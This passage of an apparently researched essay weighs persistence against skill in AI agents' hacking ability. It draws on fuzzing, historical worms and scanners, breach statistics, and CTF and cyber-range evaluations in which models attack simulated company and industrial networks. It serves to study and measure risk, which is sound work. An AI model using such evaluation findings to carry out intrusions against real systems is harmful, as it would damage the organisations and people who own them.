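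Fuzzing missed the flaw mainly because of how it was set up and used. One set-up left out the feature that contained the flaw, and another used an older copy of the code, from before the flaw existed. A third would have covered it, but few people seem to have used that one. More machines would not have helped the first two set-ups, because neither ran the faulty code.

The Big Sleep team then ran AFL with a suitable set-up and checked that the sample inputs contained the two terms needed to trigger the flaw, but AFL had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. The team also tried to make the task easier, and concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to one that triggers it. Reaching new code was a poor guide to finding this flaw. AFL was also at a disadvantage because random changes to a database query usually produce something that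 SQLite rejects at once.

Big Sleep's agent, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, began with a recent change to SQLite and instructions to look for related problems. It read the code, suspected a mistake in how SQLite handles certain conditions, and wrote a test. The test failed because an optional component was missing, so the agent searched the code for a substitute and tried again. SQLite eventually crashed, but because of a slightly different bug from the one the agent was looking for, and the agent explained the cause precisely only after the crash. Its understanding was incomplete and it had some luck, but it searched in a much more promising place than random changes to inputs would have.

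At the time, the Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as good at finding vulnerabilities. Models have improved greatly since then. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with earlier models on open-source programs from the OSS-Fuzz collection, which were already set up for regular fuzzing. Mythos Preview caused hundreds of crashes in these programs, which is broader evidence than one bug in FFmpeg, though SQLite shows that a program can be in the collection while some of its code goes untested.

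### How far the lesson carries over to agents

*The Fuzzing Hype-Train* describes fuzzing as a brute-force search. Fuzzing therefore needs each input to be cheap. An agent's tries cost far more. Mythos Preview's runs on OpenBSD cost up to $20 each on average, while a fuzzer can make about 1.4 billion tries for $20 if a processor costs 5 cents an hour and makes 1,000 tries a second.

An agent can be worth that price when it can read in the code what a fuzzer would have to guess. Suppose a flaw appears only when an input contains several exact bytes and the program checks them all at once. The next table compares a fuzzer at the price above with an agent that costs $20 a run and finds the flaw in 1% of runs, however many bytes the program checks. The figures are hypothetical averages.

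| Exact bytes needed | Fuzzer's cost per success | Agent's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.23 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $60 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $15,000 | $2,000 |
| 6 | $3.9 million | $2,000 |

The fuzzer is far cheaper than an agent for flaws that need up to four bytes, but prohibitively expensive for those that need more than five. This resembles Böhme and Paul's result about rare errors and supports their idea of starting with cheap tests. Someone who uses an agent to search code that nobody has fuzzed may pay $2,000 for a bug that a fuzzer would have found for less than a dollar. Agents can also run fuzzers, so an attacker can use both.

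The exponential growth in effort that Böhme and Falk describe probably applies to repeated runs of the same model as well. Their explanation requires only that each run has some chance of finding each flaw and that these chances vary widely from flaw to flaw. Each doubling of the number of runs would then find about the same number of new flaws. A better model can raise the chances for many flaws at once, as AFL did when it replaced blind fuzzing. The rule would also be weaker for agents that learn from earlier runs, since it depends on the search method staying the same.

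How agents share work may matter too. In a small experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their saved inputs gained little more from working in parallel than 32 blind ones. Agents that cannot see one another's findings may likewise repeat one another's work. Assigning each agent a different file, as Carlini and colleagues did, avoids some of this repetition and makes the search more like Böhme and Paul's systematic method.

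Agents have adopted an important advantage of fuzzing, its automatic checks. With tools that testers developed to catch memory errors, an agent can confirm whether a suspected flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 bug reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for Firefox with this kind of check, and every one was correct. Other flaws, such as a website showing one customer another's records, may not disrupt the program, and a standard fuzzer would then miss them however many times it ran. An agent can compare what the program does with what it should do, but its judgement may be wrong, and without a reliable check more runs also produce more false alarms.

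Fuzzers also work on a copy of the program that the tester can reset after every crash. An agent looking for flaws in open-source code can reset its copy too, but an agent attacking a live system can't reset its target. What fuzzing shows about large numbers of tries therefore applies much better to finding vulnerabilities than to breaking into networks.

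## Whether known weaknesses are enough: scanners, worms and breach records

Attackers have often broken into live systems without discovering anything new. Since 1988, simple programs have broken into thousands and later hundreds of thousands of machines by repeating the same few methods. How much of the world's computing is open to such methods depends partly on what the attacker wants. For an attacker who targets many machines, one weak machine in a thousand can be enough, but someone who wants to get into a particular organisation needs a weak machine there.

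### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, or Internet worm, a self-spreading program. It could break into a computer in four ways. Two used flaws in common Unix programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up other users. The other two were guessing passwords and abusing a feature that let people move between trusted machines without typing a password.

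The worm's password guessing relied purely on persistence. According to Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, it started with obvious choices such as the account name, went on to a list of 432 words and finally tried a spelling dictionary. Each machine kept its passwords in scrambled form in a file that any user could read, so the worm could check its guesses there without being locked out. Some sites reported that it quickly guessed more than half of their passwords.

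Nobody knows exactly how far the worm spread. GAO (1989), the agency that audits the US government for Congress, traced the widely repeated figure of 6,000 machines to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the computers at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated 1,000 to 3,000. The internet had about 60,000 computers, so the worm probably reached between 2% and 10% of them.

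The worm made break-ins easy to repeat, but someone still had to work out each method beforehand. Its attack on the user-lookup program worked only on VAX computers. On Sun computers, the attack just crashed the program, because the worm had no suitable code for them. Spafford thinks the missing code would have taken only hours to write. Repeated attempts didn't help where none of the methods worked. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in 12 hours, all of which failed because no machine was susceptible.

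Some known flaws stayed open even after the publicity. According to GAO, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two program flaws more than a month later. In separate break-ins that November and December, intruders used another known flaw. In one case the manufacturer had not supplied a fix, and in another a fix was available but nobody had installed it.

### SATAN

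In April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, for free. It checked the computers on a network for about ten well-known weaknesses, so users no longer had to understand a weakness to find it. It showed the results in a web browser, with an explanation of each weakness and how to fix it.

Critics feared that people with little skill would use SATAN to find victims all over the internet. Its defenders replied that attackers already had such tools and most administrators did not. The wave of break-ins some critics predicted did not appear. This is only weak evidence that the release was harmless, because records of break-ins were poor. According to Spafford, as late as 2003 no organisation was collecting reports of most security incidents.

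SATAN made it easy to find machines with known weaknesses, but attackers still needed a working exploit to break in, and administrators still had to install the fixes.

### ZMap

Searching the whole internet remained slow for much longer. IPv4, the older and still common address system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and scanning the public ones with standard tools took weeks or many machines. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free scanner that did it in under 45 minutes from one mid-range computer with a fast connection.

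ZMap gets its speed by doing very little at each address. It sends one small message to every address in random order, keeps no record of which addresses it has contacted and never resends lost messages. As a result, it misses about 2% of the machines, but it runs 1,300 times as fast as the standard tool on that tool's most aggressive default settings.

Durumeric and colleagues tested what this speed meant for security. In January 2013, the researcher HD Moore disclosed flaws in software that lets home and office devices find one another on a network. The flaws affected 6,900 products, although the software's makers had already fixed many of them. Two weeks later, ZMap took less than two hours to find 15.7 million such devices, and at least 3.4 million of them still ran a vulnerable version. The researchers wrote the extra code for the scan in about four hours. They concluded that an attacker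 with a working exploit could have infected all the vulnerable devices within hours of the disclosure.

The 3.4 million devices took up less than 0.1% of all addresses, so even a very small share of the internet can include millions of targets. But the researchers only identified vulnerable versions and did not break into any devices. An attacker would have needed an exploit that worked on thousands of different products.

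A reply to a ZMap scan shows only that a service may be present. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ten Years of ZMap* that most of the work comes afterwards, when other tools have to identify the service. Only 3% of unencrypted web services use the standard port, the numbered channel where a scanner would normally look for them. A scan from outside also cannot detect machines behind an organisation's firewall.

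By early 2024 ZMap produced more than a third of all internet-wide scanning traffic. Most of its traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, many of which use it to tell customers what they have left exposed. Criminals used it too, and variants of two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) began using it between 2021 and 2023.

### Mirai and the default passwords

One of those botnets, Mirai, first appeared in August 2016. In its original form, it logged in to cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords, so it needed no programming flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 study by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructed the botnet's growth from network records, decoy devices and more than a thousand samples of the program.

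Mirai carried a list of 62 username and password pairs. Each infected device contacted random addresses and, when a suitable device answered, tried ten randomly chosen pairs from the list. If the target accepted just one of the 62 pairs, ten different guesses had a 16% chance of including it. After 20 such visits, the chance that at least one had succeeded was about 97%. With hundreds of thousands of infected devices constantly searching, a vulnerable device was likely to receive many visits.

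Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours, then levelled off between 200,000 and 300,000. These figures are estimates of how many devices were active at once. Researchers saw Mirai traffic from 55 million addresses, but home devices often change address, so counting addresses would have greatly exaggerated its size.

Mirai had no persistence in the security sense of the word, because restarting a device removed it. But the device still had its default password, so another infected device could break in again.

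Mirai's operators used the devices to flood other people's systems with traffic, disrupting the security news site Krebs on Security, the hosting company OVH and Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. OVH reported more than a terabit of traffic per second, the largest publicly known attack of its kind at the time, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks in about five months. They concluded that attackers using "novice malicious techniques" could take over enough weak devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. An organisation that fixes all its own known weaknesses can therefore still be attacked through devices that other people have not fixed.

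Extra skill did make the botnet larger. In late November 2016 one group of operators added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000. It fell after the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom fixed its customers' routers, and by the end of February 2017 about 100,000 remained.

Mirai is strong evidence that anyone with a short list of passwords can take over huge numbers of devices on the internet. It is much weaker evidence about companies and governments, because most of the devices that the researchers could identify were cameras, video recorders and home routers.

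### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two attacks in 2017 reached large organisations through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed. On 12 May, two months after the fix was released, the WannaCry worm began encrypting people's files and demanding payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments.

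NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began with a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. The US government later put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also collected passwords on the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, so it could spread even to computers that had Microsoft's fix.

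WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017, so the attackers did not have to find the flaw or write the exploit themselves. Former NSA operators told The New York Times in 2019 that this work had taken the agency almost a year.

A known weakness is often a former zero-day, so attackers who rely on known weaknesses may be reusing someone else's skill. WannaCry and NotPetya show that this reuse can cause enormous harm, but not that skill was unnecessary. Attackers would depend less on such reuse if agents could write exploits for software that experts have neglected.

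### How recorded break-ins begin

Worms are unusual events, so records of ordinary break-ins are a useful comparison. The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a large collection every year. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, provides independent figures from its own 2025 cases in *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

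The table shows how the break-ins began. It uses Verizon figures as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* and by the security company Descope, and Mandiant figures as reported by SecurityWeek. Phishing means tricking people into giving up a password or running harmful software.

| How the break-in began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability, whether known or zero-day | 31% | 32% |
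| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 17% (11% by voice, 6% by email) |
| Access from an earlier break-in | no figure | 10% |

Even if every exploited vulnerability had been a zero-day, more than two-thirds of these break-ins would have begun in some other way. This supports Rob Joyce's claim that attackers can get in without zero-days, at least for the first step. It does not show that known weaknesses explain nearly all break-ins, because exploited vulnerabilities and stolen credentials together make up 44% of Verizon's cases and 41% of Mandiant's, and some of those vulnerabilities must have been zero-days. Many of the other break-ins began when an attacker deceived someone.

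The figures for exploited vulnerabilities do not separate zero-days from known flaws, and the other evidence is mixed. Attackers have many known flaws to choose from. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the organisations Verizon surveyed had completely fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws attackers already use. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers think exploitation has increased mainly because organisations cannot keep up with fixes, and less because of AI.

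The average time to exploit can be negative even if most break-ins do not use zero-days. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives Mandiant's estimate of this average as minus seven days, meaning that on average attackers used a flaw a week before its fix came out. A small number of flaws can produce such an average. If attackers use two flaws 75 days before the fix and eight others ten days after it, the average is minus seven days. The average also counts each flaw once, whereas a single flaw may lead to thousands of break-ins after its fix comes out.

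In Verizon's reports, the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose from about 6% in 2022 to 20% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. The share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% between the 2025 and 2026 reports, though part of that drop reflects a change in Verizon's method. Mandiant, by contrast, has ranked exploits as the most common way in for six years running.

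Neither set of figures can show what current agents do. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that its data predate the latest models. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to "human and systemic failures".

### What the breach records miss

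Breach records contain only break-ins that someone noticed, and skilled attackers are probably better at staying unnoticed. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone discovered them, but 122 days in espionage cases. Some spies were presumably never discovered. If those undiscovered spies used zero-days more often than other intruders, the records understate how much zero-days matter.

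Investigators also cannot always tell how an intruder got in. Mandiant's percentages cover only the cases where it identified the method, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Stolen passwords may therefore be undercounted, because a login with one can look like any other login. Suppose attackers exploit a vulnerability in 50 break-ins and use a stolen password in another 50. If investigators identify the method in 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, they will report that two-thirds began with a vulnerability, when the true share was half.

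The choice of cases also affects the figures. Mandiant's come from its investigations of targeted attacks on organisations, so a shop or a small clinic is less likely to appear in them. Verizon combines data from many contributors, so a change in contributors could look like a change in attackers' behaviour.

Counting only the first step of a breach leaves out much of the attack. Stolen credentials were the first step in 13% of the breaches Verizon counted, but they played a part at some point in 39%, according to Descope. If an attacker exploits a flaw to get in and then uses stolen passwords to move around, the first-step figures include that breach only under vulnerabilities.

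Most importantly, the records count only break-ins, so they cannot show how many organisations had the same weakness and were not breached, or whether fixing it would have kept the attackers out. *Ten Years of ZMap* cites earlier research that found more breaches at organisations with visibly poor settings and missing updates. That is some evidence that fixing known weaknesses prevents breaches, but these organisations may also be careless in other ways.

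### What an agent can do that a scanner cannot

MalwareTech points out that ordinary software automated simple attacks long ago, so agents may add little. On this view, any system that a fixed program could break into has either been attacked already or has escaped only because attackers cannot make money from it, as one would expect from Herley's economics.

But scanners and worms can only use patterns that someone has written in advance. Mirai could not get into a camera whose default password was not among its 62 pairs, however many times it tried. People had to extend the list, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 different lists in later samples, with 371 passwords between them. The Morris worm had the same limitation on Sun computers. WannaCry largely stopped spreading after Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the worm checked before it ran, and the copies already in circulation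 could not change their behaviour in response.

An agent can read an error message, work out why a method failed and change it to suit the system. Unlike a scanner that lists exposed services, it can also act on what it finds, for example by recognising that a document on one machine contains a password for another. Verizon's figures suggest this could matter a lot, since attackers use stolen credentials at some point in three times as many breaches as they do at the first step.

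This is a good answer to the objection, but it weakens the argument for persistence, because adapting a known method takes skill. An agent below some minimum level of skill would be no better than a scanner.

How much agents add depends on how many systems resist every ready-made attack but are vulnerable to a known method adapted to them. Suppose a fixed program can break into one system in 2,000, and an agent that costs $2 per system can break into one in 100 of the others. The agent then breaks into about 20 times as many systems as the program, for around $200 each. If it can break into only one in 10,000 of the others, it adds just a fifth to the program's total, and each break-in costs $20,000. The breach records do not show which case is closer to reality.

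Researchers could measure the value of adapting by giving an agent and a conventional set of attack tools equal budgets and the same realistic test systems, with only known weaknesses. They would count the systems that only the agent broke into. Repeating the test with models of different strength would show how much skill adapting takes. If a cheap model did nearly as well as the best one, breadth of attack would be a greater danger than skill.

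Researchers could gather evidence from real attacks by putting pairs of decoy systems on the internet. Both decoys in a pair would have the same known weakness, but one would have an unusual set-up that makes standard tools fail. A rise in break-ins on the unusual decoys would suggest that attackers had become able to adapt at scale. If attackers kept breaking into the ordinary decoys and leaving the unusual ones alone, agents would be adding little to what scanners and worms already do.

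## How agents' success grows with tokens and attempts in tests

Researchers can run one model on a prepared test system with both small and large budgets, or run several models with the same budget. These comparisons can separate persistence from skill far better than breach records can. Most of them use CTF tasks.

### CTF scores from 2024 to 2026

Kassianik and colleagues compared costs on Cybench, a public set of 39 CTF tasks from professional competitions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most models below 25% until late 2024. GPT-5.5 had reached 94.1% by July 2026.

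Scores on public tasks can be too high because a model may have read the solutions during training, so Irregular also keeps private tasks. The hardest require work such as combining several vulnerabilities or analysing an undocumented network protocol. Models scored near zero on these until mid-2025 and about 60% by the end of that autumn. Irregular attributes the rise partly to better software around the models, so the rise does not reflect skill alone.

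AISI's CTF tasks have become too easy to separate the best models. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. In May 2026 AISI reported results on its six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

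A low score is now harder to interpret than a high one, because it can reflect refusal rather than a lack of skill. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused in all 117 attempts before using any tools.

### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, evaluators usually gave models small budgets because extra tokens rarely changed the result. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the agent's loop. When a run held more text than the model could handle at once, software condensed the earlier part so the model could continue.

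About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, so the models would have failed them in a test capped at 10 million. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. These sums would deter few attackers, but they add up for evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks several times.

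AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per run, which might cost between $250 and $1,500 at the prices AISI paid. Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern in fuzzing, where each doubling of the number of machines uncovered roughly the same number of new bugs.

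The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, but it showed that newer models gained more from large budgets than older models did when both used similar software.

### Why the average rises smoothly

The average success rate across tasks can rise smoothly with more tokens even when success on each task comes quite suddenly. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that a model's successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. Below that range the model almost always fails, and above it its success rate is close to its maximum for the task.

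Suppose a test has ten tasks. A model needs 100,000 tokens to solve the first and twice as many for each task after that, up to about 51 million for the tenth. Each doubling of the token budget then adds one solved task and raises the success rate by ten percentage points, even though each individual task goes straight from failed to solved once the budget is large enough.

If an agent kept making fresh guesses with the same small chance of success each time, it would need about 22 times as many tokens to succeed 90% of the time as to succeed 10% of the time. Jorgensen and colleagues found a narrower range, which suggests that a long run is usually one piece of work that the agent builds up step by step. When a small budget cuts such a run short, the agent may not have failed at anything yet. Some of the gain from larger budgets therefore has little to do with persistence in the sense of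 trying again after failure.

Jorgensen and colleagues also found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model will solve. How an older model's success grows with its budget is therefore a poor guide to what its successor will do.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model used to solve it, across 78 CTF tasks and 211 software engineering tasks. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens even in the successful run that used the fewest, which suggests that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens and that the extra tokens were not all spent on mistakes.

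The relationship roughly follows a power law,

tokens needed ≈ *a* · (human time)^*b*,

where *a* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives some round figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the formula allows. Even with *b* at 1, a 40-hour week of work would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour's work, which is more likely to be tens or hundreds of millions than billions. The general relationship looks sound, but it cannot yet say what a week-long attack would cost.

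Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI measures this effect using a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that the model completes 80% of the time.

| Time horizon on AISI's CTF tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Best models at the time | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

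The 14-hour figure is especially rough because the longest task in the set in May 2026 took 12 hours, and the human times for most tasks were expert estimates that had not been checked against timed attempts.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's news report on the study gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. But according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

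### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues tried to find out exactly what newer models do better. For hacking, they used results from 71 of AISI's CTF tasks and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model attempted every task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models received feedback on whether they had found the flag, but not on partial progress.

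All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, but the threshold for "still improving" was low. McFadyen and colleagues required the last doubling, from 25 to 50 million tokens, to produce a gain equivalent to one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. Each model had 355 runs, so two extra successes over that doubling were enough. Some models may therefore have nearly stopped improving. AISI's finding that 8% of tasks needed more than 10 million tokens is better evidence that late gains are large enough to matter.

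They then divided the progress between models into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five runs. A single success does not count, because it may be luck.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens a model writes to solve a task within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.

The following table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest, for a CTF task of average difficulty.

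| Part | Change from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Reach | 49 percentage points more tasks |
| Efficiency | about 75% fewer tokens per solved task |
| Reliability | 22 percentage points more successful runs |

Reach and reliability improved more on harder tasks. The efficiency figure is based on different sets of tasks for different models, because newer models solve more of them. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

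The gain in the range of tasks solved is good evidence for the view that skill limits what agents can do. Every model had the same number of runs and the same maximum budget, yet 44 of the 71 tasks went unsolved by at least one of them. Sanfilippo would expect this, since on that view only a better model can solve certain tasks.

But a model can sometimes solve a task that is out of reach by this definition. A model that succeeds in 10% of its runs on a task has only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, but a 97% chance of doing so in 50. Part of the gain in reach may therefore come from tasks that older models could already solve occasionally, and an attacker with an older model could solve those by making more attempts. Five runs are too few to show how much of the gain comes from such tasks.

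Newer models also benefited more from persistence. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model's success rate rose per tenfold increase in tokens, counting from the point where it began to solve tasks. Ranking the models by this measure gave nearly the same order as ranking them by release date, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is an exact match. An attacker with a large token budget therefore has even more reason to use the latest model.

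### One long run or many short ones

An attacker can use a large token budget for one long run or divide it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, but only on tasks outside security. The most similar to hacking was TerminalBench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands. With a total of 10 million tokens, models solved an average of 65.7% of the tasks in one long run and 72.0% in ten shorter ones.

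Dividing the budget into several short runs helped only when the total was at least 5 million tokens, because with less than that the runs ended before the agent got far enough. It also helped newer models less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. Newer models seem to be better at noticing and correcting mistakes during a run, so they gain less from starting again.

Even so, long runs seem to lose their advantage eventually. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks, none of them about hacking. It scored their solutions on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Independent tries gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten equally good tries will beat one further try ten times out of eleven.

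The agents kept improving up to the limit, but late in a run, letting them continue helped only about as much as starting fresh runs would have. If the same is true of hacking, an attacker with a very large budget would do better to divide it among several long runs. The best length for those runs is unknown and probably increases with each new model.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

CTF tasks mostly test one technique at a time. AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and Breunig based the comparison with proof of work on it. The agent starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. Along the way it must collect passwords, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work.

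No model has finished this range with fewer than 30 million tokens. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the later version in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's results from May 2026.

The difference between the two versions could be luck. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. A real improvement is more likely given the results on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an organisation with industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it and got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part. The newer version, with the same limit of 100 million tokens, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

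McFadyen and colleagues looked at how five models' progress on "The Last Ones" grew with their token budgets. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens, while the other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stopped making progress early in the attack, and more tokens did not help. This is one of the clearest examples of a skill ceiling in a hacking test. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

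Neither range has active defenders or the usual security tools. As AISI acknowledges, the results show that Mythos Preview can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has access, but they don't show that it could take over a well-defended one.

This omission particularly favours persistent agents. Suppose that each attempt at a step in a defended network has a 5% chance of getting the agent noticed and shut out. An agent that gets all 32 steps right the first time would finish undetected about 19% of the time, while one that needs three attempts per step would do so less than 1% of the time. On AISI's ranges, both would get the same score, though the second would use more tokens. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

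### Servers with known vulnerabilities

The tests so far provide little evidence about breadth, where an agent tries many systems for weaknesses that defenders already know about. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes closer. It used 300 servers, each running one program with a known vulnerability alongside one or three programs without any. The agent received only the server's network address and a set of common security tools. It had to find the vulnerable program and use the flaw to gain control of the server.

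The 19 models that Luo and colleagues tested succeeded on between 10.7% and 69.3% of the servers, and models that were better in general also did better on this test. Exploiting known weaknesses therefore still takes skill, at least when nobody tells the agent which weakness to look for. Luo and colleagues attributed most of the best models' failures to inadequate tools or poor use of them, not to the models' reasoning. Better tools might therefore raise the top score without any change in the model.

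The best model succeeded 6.5 times as often as the worst. An attacker with a huge supply of similar servers could still prefer the worst model if it cost less than about a sixth as much per server. But the 300 servers contained only 30 different vulnerabilities, with ten servers for each. The worst model may have exploited about three of them reliably and the others never, in which case more attempts at the same servers would not help. The test also had no active defenders.

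*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested separately whether agents can find known vulnerabilities and whether they can exploit them, using five openly available agents and 50 vulnerabilities in web software. The agents exploited up to 90% of the vulnerabilities when given accurate descriptions. When they had to identify the vulnerabilities themselves, they found only about 50%, mainly because they misread the untidy output of their tools. In the dispute over Mythos Preview, by contrast, small models could often recognise a new vulnerability when shown the right code but could not exploit it. One likely reason for the difference is that attackers can often find a ready-made exploit for a known vulnerability, so the harder part is choosing the right one.

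Newer models also did substantially better with the same surrounding software in *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, 2026), which warns against crediting an agent's design for gains that come from its model.

### From chatbots to agents

RAND, an American research organisation, has compared what people can do with an AI chatbot to what an agent can do with hardly any human help. In the first study, novices and people with technical backgrounds had up to eight hours to attempt CTF tasks with leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks.

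In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every task, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when programs stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same.

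That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers did not ask novices to try. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of two changes, since the 2026 models were more skilled than the chatbots and could also run commands and react to the results by themselves. A person who copies suggestions from a chatbot has to understand them well enough to use them, and may give up after a few errors. An agent doesn't depend on such a person, so some of the improvement probably comes from persistence. To find out how much, researchers could run the 2025 models as agents on the same tasks.

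Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use changes that a different model had made to the target in an earlier attack, which saved time and money. This suggests that incomplete clean-up after one break-in could make the next one easier. It also means not every solution in the test started from an untouched system.

### Recovering from errors

Agents can use a large budget well only if they recover when something goes wrong, and many models were still bad at this recently. In late 2025, Irregular saw the same weaknesses in planning, memory and recovery that AISI described, although models were much better at single steps, such as writing a correct command.

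Liu, Yu and colleagues reported much the same in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), after testing models on Cybench. The agents often solved easy and moderately hard tasks at the first attempt, but consistently failed tasks that needed long planning. When a first attempt failed, they typically neither corrected the error nor changed their approach, so more tokens are of little use to agents like these.

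This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that models could make good use of 50 million tokens, but the two studies covered different models. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models available by the end of January 2026, many of them smaller than the leading models. AISI dates the change to models released from November 2025 onwards. The ability to recover from errors was probably new then and limited to a few of the best models. It had clearly spread by mid-2026, since DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model, gained ten percentage points on Cybench when Kassianik and colleagues gave it a larger budget.

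### How much of the gain is persistence

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes between models using more computing power because they are doing larger tasks and models using more for the same amount of work. Only the second resembles persistence. AISI's finding that token use rises with task length suggests that much of the growth in budgets comes from larger tasks. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to finish "The Last Ones" is mostly doing work that would take a human expert about 20 hours, although some of those tokens go to mistakes and second attempts.

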